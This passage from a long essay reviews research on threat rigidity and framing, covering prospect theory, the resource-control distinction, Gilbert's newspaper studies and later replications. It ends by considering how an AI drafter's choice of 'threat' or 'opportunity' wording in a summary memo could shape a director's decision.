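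According to Stoker and colleagues, a 2016 study by Aghion and colleagues found that organisations hit harder by the financial crisis decentralised more, the opposite of what the thesis predicts. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), in *Organizing For Resilience*, object more broadly that researchers have concentrated on failure and decline, and have assumed that organisations naturally respond rigidly to adversity. This is a fair criticism of much of the later work, but less so of the 1981 paper, which predicted that some threatened groups would loosen control.

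### What four decades of research established

In the dissertation *Threat Rigidity*, Martins (2017) calls the threat-rigidity thesis one of the most cited theories of organisational decline, but says that only a few papers had tried to confirm it, with mixed results. Martins also notes that the concept is still vague, a problem that Staw and colleagues had themselves warned about.

DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar judgement in *Old Habits Die Hard*, a review for the *Journal of Management*. They describe the thesis as popular in many fields, but complain that studies have not been faithful to its assumptions and core arguments, and that the theory has developed little. They ask researchers to clarify what kinds of threat produce rigid responses and under what conditions, basic questions that are still open after more than forty years. They also ask for better methods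 for following the effects across levels and over time.

The complaint about faithfulness matters because the thesis includes a mechanism. Threatened organisations are supposed to change less because they use less information and centralise control. A study that finds only that they change less can't distinguish this mechanism from a shortage of cash or a sensible decision to wait, and citing Staw and colleagues doesn't show which one occurred. The same problem arises when researchers assume that rigidity is harmful without checking whether the old response suited the new situation, or predict that a group will become more cohesive without checking whom its members blame.

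The research supports a more limited claim than the thesis's popularity suggests. Threat can make people cling to their first views, make groups more uniform and make some managers slightly more directive. These effects aren't reliable enough to predict that a particular company will become rigid, and none of the studies described here follows a single threat from individuals through groups to the whole organization.

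### Whether a label counts as a threat

Nearly all of this evidence concerns real adversity, such as a recession, a contract dispute or a technology that could destroy an industry. The word "threat" in a memo is much milder. Staw and colleagues wrote about threats to vital interests, but a director can read the word without believing that anything vital is at stake. The Texas college presidents may have seen every case as an opportunity, whatever its label.

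A label could still start the chain if it changed how the director perceived the situation, because the studies of threat states suggest that people's perception of a situation affects how rigidly they think. A label should influence perception most when the facts are ambiguous and the possible loss is large. Hearing "this is a threat" might frighten a director who had not yet considered that the rival could bankrupt the company, but it probably wouldn't if the rival could take only three customers.

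Experiments have not yet shown that labeling an issue a threat leads managers to use less information or centralize decisions. Zürn and colleagues describe their scenarios as the first experimental evidence that threats cause rigidity, and say that earlier evidence on innovation came from incidental observations and case studies. But their scenarios varied more than the label, and they did not measure how much information participants used or who made the decision. Highhouse and Yüce varied the wording, but their participants only chose between two options, so they had no opportunity to ignore information or exclude colleagues from the decision.

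The label "threat" might also produce rigid-looking behaviour without causing stress. A director may infer from the word that a loss is likely and that they have little control, as Dutton and Jackson proposed, and so decide to tighten approvals. A company may also have a rule that threats go straight to the finance chief. In both cases, control moves upwards because people think that is how a threat should be handled.

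These explanations lead to different predictions. Stress affects a person's thinking in general, so a director alarmed by the memo should also be more rigid about other decisions that afternoon, such as whether to renew a depot's lease. If the director has only inferred something about the rival, the lease decision should stay the same.

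## Losing resources and losing control: two kinds of threat with opposite predictions

Prospect theory predicts that the dishwasher director will take risks to avoid a loss, while the threat-rigidity thesis predicts caution. Both could be right, since a typical threat involves both a probable loss and a lack of control. Prospect theory may describe how people respond to the loss, and the threat-rigidity thesis how they respond to the lack of control. If so, the director's response would depend on whether the rival seems to endanger the company's money or its ability to decide its own future.

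The idea draws on a 1995 essay by Ocasio. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) turned the idea into a model and tested it in *Organizational actions in response to threats and opportunities*, and George and colleagues extended the model in 2006.

### Why the two losses might have different effects

Kahneman and Tversky tested prospect theory with problems that involved losing money or lives at known odds. Later researchers applied it to managers' pay and firms' return on equity, so George and colleagues treat it as a theory about tangible resources. They add that managers who will lose money if they carry on as before have a reason to search more widely, even among options that others in their industry would disapprove of.

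The organisational studies behind the threat-rigidity thesis mostly concerned chaotic situations, in which managers could not predict the effects of their actions. Managers who don't know the odds can't take a calculated gamble, but repeating what worked last time at least gives them back some feeling of control.

Some evidence from outside management supports the link between control and risk-taking. People are more willing to bet on subjects they know about, and when they have an illusion of control. George and colleagues also cite people who doubt their self-control and put money into Christmas savings accounts that pay little or no interest. That example is less convincing, because those savers have found a sensible way to manage their own behaviour, which is a different problem from a director's inability to influence a rival.

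### Managers give reasons for both

James March and Zur Shapira interviewed managers about risk for *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987). As George and colleagues summarise the results, the managers agreed with prospect theory that missing a target justifies taking more risk and that a strong position leads to taking less. But they also thought risk more justified when the organisation had enough assets for them to feel in control of its future. When they lacked control, they compared the decision to gambling.

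These answers are compatible, because a company can miss this year's sales target and still have plenty of cash. The missed target and the ample cash then both favour taking a risk. If the dishwasher company misses its target and is also short of cash, the missed target favours taking a risk, but the lack of cash counts against it.

Shapira, in *Risk Taking*, later reported a survey of 700 managers. They tended to imagine scenarios instead of estimating probabilities, and the need to keep control and avoid particularly dangerous results strongly influenced them. In interviews and surveys, managers give reasons they find respectable, which may not be the reasons they act on. They may also call one risk "informed" because it succeeded and another "gambling" because it failed.

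### How closely the two go together

In the studies that George and colleagues review, managers' ratings of the resource and control dimensions correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so the two ratings share 25 to 31 per cent of their variation. Managers who expect a serious loss therefore usually feel less in control, but there are many exceptions. The true overlap is probably somewhat larger, because measurement error tends to make two things look less related than they are.

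An overlap of this size can hide the effects that the theory predicts. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that one extra unit of perceived resource loss raises risk-taking by b, and one extra unit of perceived loss of control lowers it by b. If the two perceptions have equal spread and correlate at r, a study that measures only resource loss will find an effect of:

b − rb = b(1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the study finds half the true effect, because the managers who saw a larger loss also tended to feel less in control. A study that averaged the two ratings into a single threat score would find no effect at all. Researchers who treat threat as one thing could therefore get weak or contradictory results even if both theories were correct. Similarly, if a memo uses the word "threat" without further explanation and the director infers both a loss and a lack of control, the two inferences have opposite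 effects, and the decision may hardly change.

### The 2001 test

Chattopadhyay and colleagues separated the two dimensions and compared two models of how organisations respond. In the first, threats and opportunities lead directly to different kinds of action, whatever the organisation is like. In the second, the response depends on the organisation's characteristics, so two companies facing the same threat may act differently. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, both directly and in combination with organisational characteristics, but opportunities had neither kind of effect.

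This is the best support for the distinction, since it concerns what organisations did. However, some managers may have settled on a cautious course first and then described events as beyond their control to justify it.

Two things make the failed prediction about opportunities less surprising. First, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton did not explicitly say how people respond to opportunities. Later researchers reversed their argument and inferred that a feeling of mastery would free managers from routine, which could be wrong even if the original argument was right. Second, managers can ignore an opportunity more safely than a threat, and if they are more sensitive to signs of threat, as Jackson and Dutton concluded, threats should be easier to link to action.

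Spare resources, or slack, could alter an organisation's response. Voss, Sirdeshmukh and Voss (2008), in *The effects of slack resources and environmental threat on product exploration*, studied non-profit professional theatres in the United States. Theatres with more slack in ordinary resources already tied up in their operations did less exploration (developing new kinds of product) and more exploitation (making more use of existing ones). The pattern varied with the kind of resource and with how threatening the environment seemed. What the dishwasher company does may therefore depend on which resources it has to spare. Cash could pay for a new machine, whereas underused repair crews are more likely to lead the director to sell more repairs.

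### Copying others or breaking with them

George and colleagues applied the distinction to legitimacy, which is an organisation's acceptance by regulators, customers, professions and others whose approval it needs. They treat copying accepted practice as cautious and departing from it as risky, because the organisation may lose support. The table lists their predictions, each with one of the earlier case studies they use as illustrations. They did not collect new data to test their theory.

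| What is at stake | Possible loss | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Depart from accepted practice. When the state of Wisconsin contributed less money, its university system abandoned its usual way of budgeting and argued for funds with "qualitative narratives". | Copy accepted practice. American cities adopted the civil service reforms of more established cities, which gave them legitimacy and kept resources coming in. |
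| Control | Copy accepted practice. Radical activist groups adopted conventional structures and procedures to keep the people they depended on from controlling them. | Depart from accepted practice. As markets replaced regulation in finance, new professional associations claimed the right to govern their field. |

The right-hand column relies on the kind of prediction that failed in the 2001 paper, although Prithviraj Chattopadhyay was an author of both papers. The case studies show that the predicted responses occur, but not that they are more common than other responses.

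Rigidity also has a different meaning in the bottom left-hand cell. In the 1981 thesis, a threatened organisation falls back on what it has practised. In this cell, it copies what is familiar in its field, which may be entirely new to the organisation. An activist group can be rigid in this sense and still change a good deal, for example by setting up its first formal committee. For the dishwasher company, the 1981 thesis predicts another round of the longer repair contracts that worked before, whereas this theory predicts that the company will copy respected suppliers elsewhere.

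A harder problem is deciding which cell a case belongs in before seeing the response. George and colleagues take examples of both kinds of loss from the former communist economies of Europe. They illustrate loss of resources with firms that had lost their Soviet markets and formed risky, loosely structured networks, and loss of control with firms that copied Western companies because the old rules no longer helped them predict anything. But firms in these countries generally faced both losses, and the main visible difference between the examples is how the firms responded.

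The same difficulty arises with the American manufacturers that faced a greater risk of losing staff and trade secrets to competitors. A firm that loses an engineer loses a resource, but if it couldn't stop the engineer from leaving, it has also lost control. These manufacturers' research became less dynamic, which fits the prediction for a loss of control. If it had become bolder, a supporter of the theory could have said that the threat concerned resources. Researchers can avoid this problem only if they measure how managers see the threat before learning the outcome.

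### The rival memo written twice

The dishwasher company's assistant could describe the rival as a threat to resources:

> A rival has entered our region with a machine priced 20 per cent below ours. If we carry on as we are, we expect to lose $300,000 in sales next year. We have several ways to respond and can choose between them in March.

Or the assistant could describe it as a threat to control:

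> A rival has entered our region with a machine priced 20 per cent below ours. Customers now start every negotiation from that price. We cannot predict what the rival will do next, and we have little influence over it.

The first memo should make the director search widely and favour a bold response, such as developing a budget machine. The second should make the director tighten approval of discounts and choose a familiar offer, or copy what other established suppliers have done. Neither memo contains the word "threat", and adding it to both would not remove the predicted difference.

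However, the director may infer what each memo leaves out. The director may take a $300,000 loss as a sign that the company is losing control of its market, and may expect an unpredictable rival to cost the company money. The more the director makes these inferences, the more alike the two responses will be.

The memos also contain different facts. Directors have good reason to respond when they have several ways to do so, and good reason not to stake much money on changing a situation they have little influence over. It would be hard to design an experiment without this difference, because having control partly means having options. A director with fewer options may look rigid only because there is less to choose from.

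In the risk experiments, participants had the same options under both wordings, but Highhouse and Yüce's participants were more cautious when the wording stressed threat. This result fits the resource-control account if the threat wording made people feel less in control. Without that assumption, a problem about money should have led to the risk-taking that prospect theory predicts.

### Varying loss and control separately

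Srivastava (2015), in *Threat, Opportunity, and Network Interaction in Organizations*, came closer to the needed test. In two experiments, 158 senior leaders at a health-care company and 129 employees of other organisations imagined a change at work. The change was either a restructuring that might place a new manager above them and reduce their pay and status (the loss version) or a growth plan that might bring them promotion (the gain version). Srivastava separately varied how much influence they would have, and asked which colleagues they would discuss the change with.

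Participants who read a loss version expected less gain, and those who read a limited-control version felt they had less influence, which shows that an experimenter can vary the two separately. Srivastava doesn't report whether the loss version also made participants feel less in control.

How people responded to limited control depended on their general outlook. People with an internal outlook believe that their own actions mostly determine what happens to them, while people with an external outlook attribute more to luck and other people. The table gives the number of colleagues a participant would consult, as predicted by Srivastava's statistical model.

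| Version | Health-care leaders | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Loss | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| More control, external outlook | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Limited control, external outlook | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| More control, internal outlook | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Limited control, internal outlook | 4.4 | 3.1 |

A possible loss made people consult about one more colleague. This is consistent with the argument that threats to resources widen the search for solutions, and hard to reconcile with the idea that every threat narrows it. Limited control made people with an external outlook consult fewer colleagues, as the threat-rigidity thesis would predict, but made people with an internal outlook consult more. If directors differ in the same way, the control memo could lead one of them to consult fewer colleagues and another to consult more. Srivastava advises caution about the difference by outlook, because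 the study did not assign people their outlook and those with different outlooks could also differ in other ways.

In the second experiment, the effect of a loss also depended on rank. Managers and executives would have consulted 2.9 colleagues under either a gain or a loss, while lower-ranking employees would have consulted 2.2 under a gain and 3.5 under a loss. But among the health-care leaders, nearly all of whom were managers or executives, a loss raised the number from 3.6 to 4.5 for those of high rank. The evidence that a loss makes a director consult more widely is therefore mixed.

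These experiments do not settle the dispute about risk, because someone might consult five colleagues and then choose the safest option, or talk to them mainly for comfort. The participants were also thinking about their own careers, and people may keep quiet about a possible promotion for fear of seeming to boast. That would lower the figures for gains even if the prospect of loss had no effect.

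### When a threat fits more than one cell

George and colleagues predict that managers who are unsure whether a threat concerns resources or control will respond to both possibilities, taking substantive action on one and symbolic action on the other. The substantive action addresses the more powerful outside party. Suppose a large restaurant chain threatens to take its business elsewhere, while a weak trade association wants a say in how the dishwasher company carries out repairs. They would expect the company to develop a new machine to keep the chain, and to adopt the association's code of practice mostly on paper.

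Companies do behave like this, but the addition makes the theory harder to refute. Bold, cautious and mixed responses can all fit it unless a researcher measures the managers' uncertainty and each party's power beforehand.

The theory gives clearer predictions when an issue is partly a threat and partly an opportunity. A probable gain in resources and a loss of control both predict caution. George and colleagues describe Czech businesses that, after privatisation, had a chance of quick profit but little control over long-term projects. Their leaders chose short-term and relatively low-risk actions. By the same reasoning, a company that expects to lose money but gain control has two reasons to be bold. An ordinary threat combines both losses, which predict opposite responses, so the prediction depends on which loss the manager has in mind.

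### The size of the loss instead of its kind

De Schryver's *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories* describes a different solution by Shimizu (2007), who divided threats by size. When losses are small, managers look for new ways to reach their targets and, as prospect theory predicts, become more willing to take risks. When losses are large, threat rigidity counteracts some of that willingness, so risk-taking should rise as performance worsens, but by less and less. Shimizu found this pattern in listed American companies' decisions to sell parts of their business.

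Selling a business is an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because a company may sell to raise cash and survive. De Schryver objects that the threat-rigidity thesis was meant for any threat, including those that don't endanger survival. He also doubts that prospect theory describes managers well, because managers, unlike people choosing between two stated gambles, can usually postpone a risky decision to learn more.

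A model that March and Shapira published in 1992 explains why size might matter. In it, managers focus on whichever is nearer, their target or the point at which the organisation fails. Suppose the dishwasher company aims for a profit of $1 million and would fail at zero. At $900,000, the director focuses on the target and takes a risk to reach it. If the risk fails and profit drops to $100,000, the director focuses on survival and avoids further risk. De Schryver adds a second manager with a lower target, say $800,000. At a profit of $900,000, this manager is satisfied and opposes the director's risk, even though both have read the same accounts.

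Size and control are hard to separate in practice, because a company close to failure has usually lost control of its future too. George and colleagues accept that prospect theory's predictions come closer to those of threat rigidity when loss and uncertainty are extreme. *Thriving on adversity*, a review illustrated with two corporate turnarounds, attributes rigidity to managers' sense that they lack time or cannot predict events. Being unable to predict events is close to lacking control, but neither solution covers the other possible cause, lack of time.

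Sarkar and Osiyevskyy (2018) concluded in *Organizational change and rigidity during crisis* that research had not yet resolved when a crisis leads to change and when it leads to rigidity. An experiment could at least separate the effect of the kind of threat from the effect of its size by giving managers two cases. In both, a new inspection rule would cost the dishwasher company 10 per cent of its profit, but only one would let the company influence how inspectors applied the rule. The resource-control distinction predicts a bolder response when the company has that influence, whereas an account based only on the size of the loss predicts the same response in both cases.

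## Newspapers facing the internet: threat perception brought money but not flexibility

Managers could work through the two inspection-rule cases in an afternoon, but a real company may take years to respond to a threat, and its response can be bold in one respect and rigid in another. Clark Gilbert, then at Harvard Business School, found this at newspapers facing the internet in the 1990s. *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) reports his study of eight newspapers in four companies, based on 62 interviews, 33 internal documents and 24 observations. Once managers saw the internet as a threat, most of the newspapers spent far more on it, but they used the money to build websites that closely resembled the printed paper.

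Gilbert sorted plans by the reason managers gave for spending money online. For example, a manager who wanted a website for classified advertisements could present the internet as a threat by warning that other sites would take the newspaper's job and car advertisements if the newspaper did nothing. The manager could also present the internet as an opportunity by arguing that the same website would reach people who never bought the paper.

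However, managers may write a plan around the argument they expect to work. Someone who privately saw the internet as an opportunity might still write about lost advertising if the board had already rejected optimistic proposals. The interviews provide some check on this, but the study probably measures a mixture of how managers labelled the internet and how they saw it.

### From slow approval to large budgets

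Proposals that presented the internet as a way to grow usually waited two years or more. In remarks published in the journalism magazine *Nieman Reports*, Gilbert said that such a business tends to suffer from "chronic undercommitment" when managers frame it as an opportunity. In his account, this happens even to good managers because they judge projects by the measures their company already uses, and a small website looks like a poor investment by those measures.

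Suppose a newspaper earns $20 million a year from classified advertising, and a website would earn $200,000. A board that reads only about the $200,000 will probably spend its money elsewhere. If the board reads instead that the paper will lose a tenth of its classified advertising without a website, $2 million is at stake. The board might fund the website in the second case but not the first simply because $2 million is more than $200,000.

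Between about 1996 and 1998, the newspapers came to see the internet as a threat, and seven of the eight then raised their online spending by 250 to 400 per cent. One of the seven increased its online staff from 15 to 40, a rise of 167 per cent. Spending may have grown faster than staff, or the spending percentages may express the new level as a share of the old one (40 is 267 per cent of 15). Either way, these were large increases for a business that had been struggling to get small ones approved.

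Gilbert uses the term *resource rigidity* for an organisation's failure to change where it invests its money, people and attention. The newspapers showed this rigidity while they left online proposals waiting, and they overcame it when they expanded their online budgets.

The newspapers did not overcome *routine rigidity*, which is the failure to change the processes that use a company's resources. As spending rose, head offices took control of the online ventures, which experimented less and built their products around print. The dishwasher company would have the same problem if it tripled its spending on winning small cafés but sent the same salespeople to offer them the repair contract it had written for large restaurants.

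Many other American newspapers used the web in this way. When Gilbert and his colleague Clay Christensen surveyed online managers at the 100 largest metropolitan newspapers in late 2000, 54 per cent described the internet as a powerful or extremely powerful threat. About half of the newspapers took more than 75 per cent of their website's content from the printed paper. Each figure covers only about half the sample, so the newspapers that felt threatened were not necessarily the ones that copied print.

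Copying print put newspapers at a disadvantage online because their websites served largely different readers and advertisers. According to Gilbert, only four in ten website readers also read the printed newspaper, and two in ten subscribed to it. He also asked newspapers in the field study to name their 25 largest print advertisers and their 25 largest online ones, and found only seven matches out of a possible 200. A sales team that visited only its usual print customers would therefore have missed most of the businesses that wanted to advertise online.

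The websites could also show different advertisements to different readers, which a printed newspaper couldn't. Half of them collected no demographic data, although the *New York Times* was charging 70 per cent more for advertisements it aimed at particular groups. The other papers had computers and staff, but still published one edition for everybody, as they had in print.

These findings fit the threat-rigidity thesis only in part. Control moved to senior managers and managers relied on what they already knew, as Staw, Sandelands and Dutton had predicted, but the newspapers did not try to save money. A researcher would have concluded that threat made the newspapers bold if they measured only budgets, or rigid if they measured only products. Such differences in measurement could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

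### The newspaper that saw an opportunity

ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises Gilbert's account as the claim that seeing a threat is both necessary and sufficient for overcoming resource rigidity. If seeing a threat is necessary, the eighth newspaper, whose managers saw the internet as an opportunity, should not have been able to increase its online spending by 200 per cent. Gilbert nevertheless treated the case as consistent with his account.

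The simplest defence is that 200 per cent is less than 250, but this changes the claim. Threat perception would only make a newspaper invest more, and would no longer be necessary for it to invest at all. One newspaper is also too few to establish even this revised claim, because percentages depend heavily on where a company starts. A newspaper that goes from $1 million to $3 million has increased its spending by 200 per cent and added $2 million, while one that goes from $200,000 to $900,000 has increased it by 350 per cent but added only $700,000.

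A better defence would be that the parent company saw a threat and provided the money, even though the newspaper's own managers saw an opportunity. This is possible, since the newspapers belonged to larger groups whose head offices controlled large budgets. But it requires evidence of what the parent company thought before it paid. Without that evidence, a supporter of the theory could explain any well-funded opportunity by supposing that someone higher up was worried.

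Neither defence convincingly supports the strict version of the claim. It is more reasonable to conclude that large increases in spending at these newspapers usually came with threat perception, but that at least one newspaper made such an increase without it.

### A separate unit for the website

Gilbert's results suggest that managers who see the internet as an opportunity may invest too little, while those who see it as a threat may spend a great deal on the wrong product. His remedy is for the parent company to treat the internet as a threat, and so provide money, while a separate unit treats it as an opportunity and decides how to use the money.

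He developed this idea in a second study, *Change in the Presence of Residual Fit* (2006), which followed one newspaper organisation's response to digital publishing over time. The two views could coexist there because the organisation had created distinct subunits. The people running the website and the print managers could each act on their own view without reconciling the two. The senior team had to manage the inconsistencies. It might have to persuade the board that the internet could ruin the newspaper while telling the website's staff to stop worrying about the newspaper.

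The survey of the 100 largest newspapers gives this remedy some support. Websites that were separate from the print organisation scored more than twice as high on Gilbert's measure of innovation as those that were part of it, and had nearly four million more pages a month. He adjusted for market size, the number of online staff, local internet use and launch date, so age and staffing alone do not explain the separate sites' higher scores.

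Among the separate sites, those whose managers kept judging them by their effect on print were less innovative and reached less of their market. A newspaper could therefore gain little from moving its online staff to another building if their manager still had to protect the printed paper's advertising.

But the newspapers chose their own structures. A publisher who already understood the internet might both set up a separate unit and hire more inventive people, so the effect of the publisher's judgement would look like an effect of the structure. A newspaper might also have made its website independent because the site was doing well. Adjusting for staff numbers does not rule out either possibility.

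Gilbert got a chance to apply his own advice in 2009, when he became chief executive of the Deseret media company in Salt Lake City, which owned a newspaper, the *Deseret News*, as well as a television and radio station. Pew Research Center reports that the newspaper lost 30 per cent of its display advertising and 70 per cent of its classified revenue between 2008 and 2010. In January 2010 the company put its websites into a separate business, Deseret Digital Media. About half of that unit's leaders came from outside the company, and it hired salespeople who sold only digital advertising.

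Gilbert estimated that digital revenue then grew by an average of 44 per cent a year for three years, enough to roughly triple it, and reached about a quarter of the company's revenue. Meanwhile, the newspaper cut 43 per cent of its workforce (57 full-time and 28 part-time employees) and narrowed its coverage to six subjects, including faith and the family.

The growth is encouraging, but it is hard to say how much the separate unit contributed, because the company also redesigned its websites, launched new products for small businesses and combined sites that had been competing with each other. Its owner, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, is the dominant religious institution in the region, and few newspapers have a similar owner or readership. The growth figures also come from the person whose theory was being tested.

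The separation may also have had a drawback. When the company examined its 100 largest advertising accounts, nearly half were spending nothing on digital advertising. Gilbert thought this showed the old organisation holding the new one back. It could equally be that separate print and digital sales teams had little reason to introduce customers to the other team.

### The replication in bookselling and telecoms

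Researchers rarely replicate case studies of this kind, but König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) did so in *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*. They used extensive data over time from companies in two other industries, German book retailing and European mobile telecommunications. Bookshops had to respond to online bookselling much as newspapers did to online news.

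König and colleagues tested Gilbert's account against what these companies did and found important anomalies. They then returned to the cases to revise the theory. They thought the problem came from treating threat and opportunity as opposite ends of one scale. They replaced that scale with two dimensions: whether managers expected a gain or a loss, and how much control they believed they had. George and colleagues had used the same dimensions to reconcile prospect theory with threat rigidity.

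The revised theory makes the following predictions about whether a company will start to invest in the new business:

| | Low perceived control | Moderate perceived control | High perceived control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers expect an imminent loss | No | Yes | No |
| Managers expect a gain | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Yes, at least if the issue seems particularly relevant |

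As Gilbert argued, the prospect of a loss can persuade a company to invest. It did so in some of these cases, but only when managers felt a moderate amount of control. Companies also invested when managers expected a gain, provided they felt strongly in control and thought the issue mattered. This makes the eighth newspaper much less surprising, since its managers may have felt confident about an opportunity they considered important.

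The result for losses plausibly arises because a bookseller who thinks Amazon will win regardless has little reason to spend money on a website, while one who is sure of keeping every customer has little reason to hurry. Only a bookseller between these extremes both fears the loss and believes that spending could prevent it. In the competing scheme's terms, this bookseller would judge the issue both urgent and feasible to resolve.

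König and colleagues found that a high level of control removed the effect of an expected loss. This is a problem for the simple version of the resource-control distinction, in which a loss of resources makes managers bold and a loss of control makes them cautious. By that reasoning, managers who expect a loss and feel fully in control should be the boldest. Perhaps managers who feel that secure do not believe the loss will happen.

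König and colleagues also explain routine rigidity differently. At the newspapers Gilbert studied, routines became more rigid as investment rose. In the revised theory, expecting a loss and feeling little control can make a company less willing to invest, and so make its routines more rigid. This makes sense if new routines cost money. A bookshop chain that won't pay for programmers or a warehouse will have to run its online shop with branch staff, who will naturally use the routines they know from the branch.

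A separate unit helped in these industries too. König and colleagues suggest that the unit's staff developed their own identity and a sense of autonomy, which led them to see the new business as a gain they could control. For Gilbert, a company has to protect the website's managers from the parent's alarm, whereas here independence itself makes people more hopeful. The two explanations are compatible, but the second implies that a company could change how its staff see a development without changing how it describes that development to them.

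FORRT's entry on *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* in an online atlas of replications records the outcome as "mixed", which seems fair. The anomalies don't prove that Gilbert misread the newspapers, because the industries were different. For instance, bookshops sell other people's products, while a newspaper's staff write most of what it sells, and this could affect how willing each is to change its routines.

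The revised theory also needs its own test. König and colleagues developed it from the cases that had contradicted Gilbert, so its fit with those cases is unsurprising. It has more conditions than Gilbert's theory, and one of them, "moderate" control, is open to interpretation, so researchers would again have to measure managers' perceptions before learning what each company spent.

ESCP, the business school of one of the researchers, nonetheless uses the study to advise managers to win commitment with either gains or losses, and to manage how much control people feel they have. Following this advice, the dishwasher company's memo about the expected loss of customers would also mention something the company could do about it. That is sensible even if the theory is wrong, because directors need to know their options.

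### Companies that fight for the old technology

Research on carburettor makers gives some reason to doubt Gilbert's assumption that building the new product around the old one is a mistake. Furr and Snow had found that these firms innovated more when fuel injection threatened to replace their product, but not whether the effort was worthwhile. Their later study, *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, followed the industry from 1979 to 1992 and found that the effort improved the firms' products, delayed the switch to fuel injection and helped many firms survive.

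The firms responded in two main ways. Some kept improving the carburettor, which Furr and Snow call extension. Others combined carburettors with electronic fuel injection in a hybrid product, which they call bridging. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption*, the two responses together slowed the adoption of fuel injection by about 25 per cent, or one year. As a result, about 18 per cent of car models kept their carburettors for an extra year, which brought in significantly more revenue.

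Firms that chose extension made better carburettors but ended up selling them to a much smaller and more specialised group of customers. Firms that made hybrids learned from them, and were more likely to survive and to switch successfully to fuel injection. *Intergenerational Hybrids* (Furr and Snow, 2015) found that what these firms learned from fuel injection improved their existing products, and that firms with better hybrids later made better products in the new technology.

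A company that retreats and stays with its old product may have made a sensible, deliberate choice. Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, argue that customers differ in what they need, so an old technology may find a secure position among those who still prefer it, or in a new market. The *Deseret News* did something similar when it cut costs and concentrated on readers who cared about faith and family.

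On this view, a newspaper website full of print articles could have been a useful hybrid. It cost little to produce and gave staff a chance to learn how people read online, while revenue from print still paid everyone's wages. Nobody knew in 2000 which online businesses would make money, so judging the website a failure then might be like judging a carburettor maker in 1985 by what its customers bought in 1995.

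The comparison is limited because carburettors and fuel injection systems are both sold to carmakers, so a firm that built a hybrid of the two stayed in touch with the customers it would need later. Newspapers' online and print advertisers hardly overlapped, so newspapers learned less about their new customers from a website built around print. The websites with separate staff were also more innovative, which suggests that staying close to print was not the best way to learn.

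The carburettor research is weaker evidence against Gilbert's claim about money. He agrees that threatened firms respond actively, since the newspapers he studied multiplied their online budgets. The disagreement is over how firms use the money, which seems to depend on how much of the old business is still useful in the new one. The carburettor studies also concern a technology that threatened a whole industry, and some of the managers who built hybrids may have seen fuel injection mainly as an opportunity.

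### Did seeing a threat cause the spending?

Gilbert's best evidence that threat perception led to the spending is the order of events. Proposals that presented the internet as an opportunity waited for funding, and newspapers committed money only after managers accepted the argument that it was a threat. This makes it less likely that managers invented the threat afterwards to justify what they had spent.

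But between 1996 and 1998, growing use of the internet made it both a greater threat to print and a better investment. A board that ignored whether a plan mentioned threats or opportunities would still have had good reason to spend more in 1998 than in 1995. Market growth could also explain the two-year wait. If the opportunity proposals mostly came first, when few readers were online, boards may have rejected them for being too early rather than for being optimistic.

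Spending can closely follow the market, as it did at the Italian publisher GEDI, which owns the newspaper *La Repubblica*. *Unpacking the Disruption Process* (Cozzolino, Verona and Rothaermel, 2018) describes GEDI as seeing the internet as an opportunity in its first years online. It launched a news website in 1997 with three journalists of its own, while smaller competitors were still posting copies of their printed pages. It then invested heavily in an internet subsidiary, Kataweb, which employed 100 people and offered email, blogs and internet telephone calls.

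GEDI committed serious money without an obvious threat. In 2001 internet stocks collapsed two weeks before Kataweb's planned flotation, and GEDI stopped investing in new digital activities until almost 2005. Its spending had risen during the boom, as one would expect if the prospects of the online market mattered more than whether managers saw a threat.

When companies such as Google and Facebook later began to threaten publishers, GEDI turned to alliances and acquisitions. Cozzolino and colleagues call this response defensive, but it brought more outside knowledge into the company, the opposite of falling back on familiar methods.

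GEDI is only one company, and Cozzolino and colleagues chose it partly because it adopted new technology unusually quickly. They also treat its early experiments as consistent with seeing an opportunity, which is weaker evidence than asking managers at the time would have been. The case can show that a publisher may invest heavily without first seeing a threat, but not how often that happens.

Gilbert also picked the newspapers as extreme cases, which makes contrasts easier to see but leaves out ordinary newspapers that saw some threat and some opportunity and increased their budgets moderately. Perception and spending may be less closely related among those newspapers. The eight newspapers also belonged to only four companies. If one head office became worried about the internet and raised the budgets of both its newspapers, the two cases are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

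The study also did not randomly assign managers' perceptions. A newspaper that earned a lot from classified advertising had more to lose from the internet and probably more cash to spend on it. It could have had both more worried managers and a larger online budget, even if the worry had no effect on the budget.

Another problem with the claim about routines is that the money itself may have made them more rigid. A head office that lets 15 people experiment may reasonably want to approve their plans once there are 40 of them and their budget has more than doubled. To show that threat perception was responsible, Gilbert would have needed several newspapers that expanded just as much because they saw an opportunity. Only one newspaper in his study expanded for that reason, and it expanded somewhat less.

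GEDI also had trouble changing its routines in the years when it saw the internet as an opportunity. In the mid-1990s it learned of a prototype for a personalised news service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and in 1997 it tried to turn it into a business. The MIT team used open-source software, but GEDI entered a strict and costly partnership with Microsoft that left little room to experiment, and the project failed. One of GEDI's strategists blamed a publishing culture in which management allowed people to experiment only "in the old way". This happened without a perceived threat, so a newspaper that had seen the internet only as an opportunity might still have built its website around print.

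## How much an AI drafter gains by choosing the label

At the newspapers Gilbert studied, a manager who wanted money for a website had to choose whether to present the internet as a threat or an opportunity. A manager who asks an AI drafter to write the plan leaves that choice to the drafter, often without realising there was one.

Suppose the dishwasher company's AI drafter condenses forty pages of emails from the sales staff, a market report and a list of contract renewals into half a page. The managing director reads the summary, perhaps looks up a figure or two, and decides what to do about the rival.

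The label in a memo can come from the source material or from the drafter. If the head of sales has written that the rival threatens a fifth of the company's customers, the drafter may repeat the word "threatens", or may recommend something more cautious because of it. The drafter may also call the rival an opportunity even though nothing in the forty pages of source material does. Either can happen without the drafter having an aim, because training makes some phrases more likely than others. The director reads the same memo whether or not there was an aim behind it.

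### The same case in gain and loss wording

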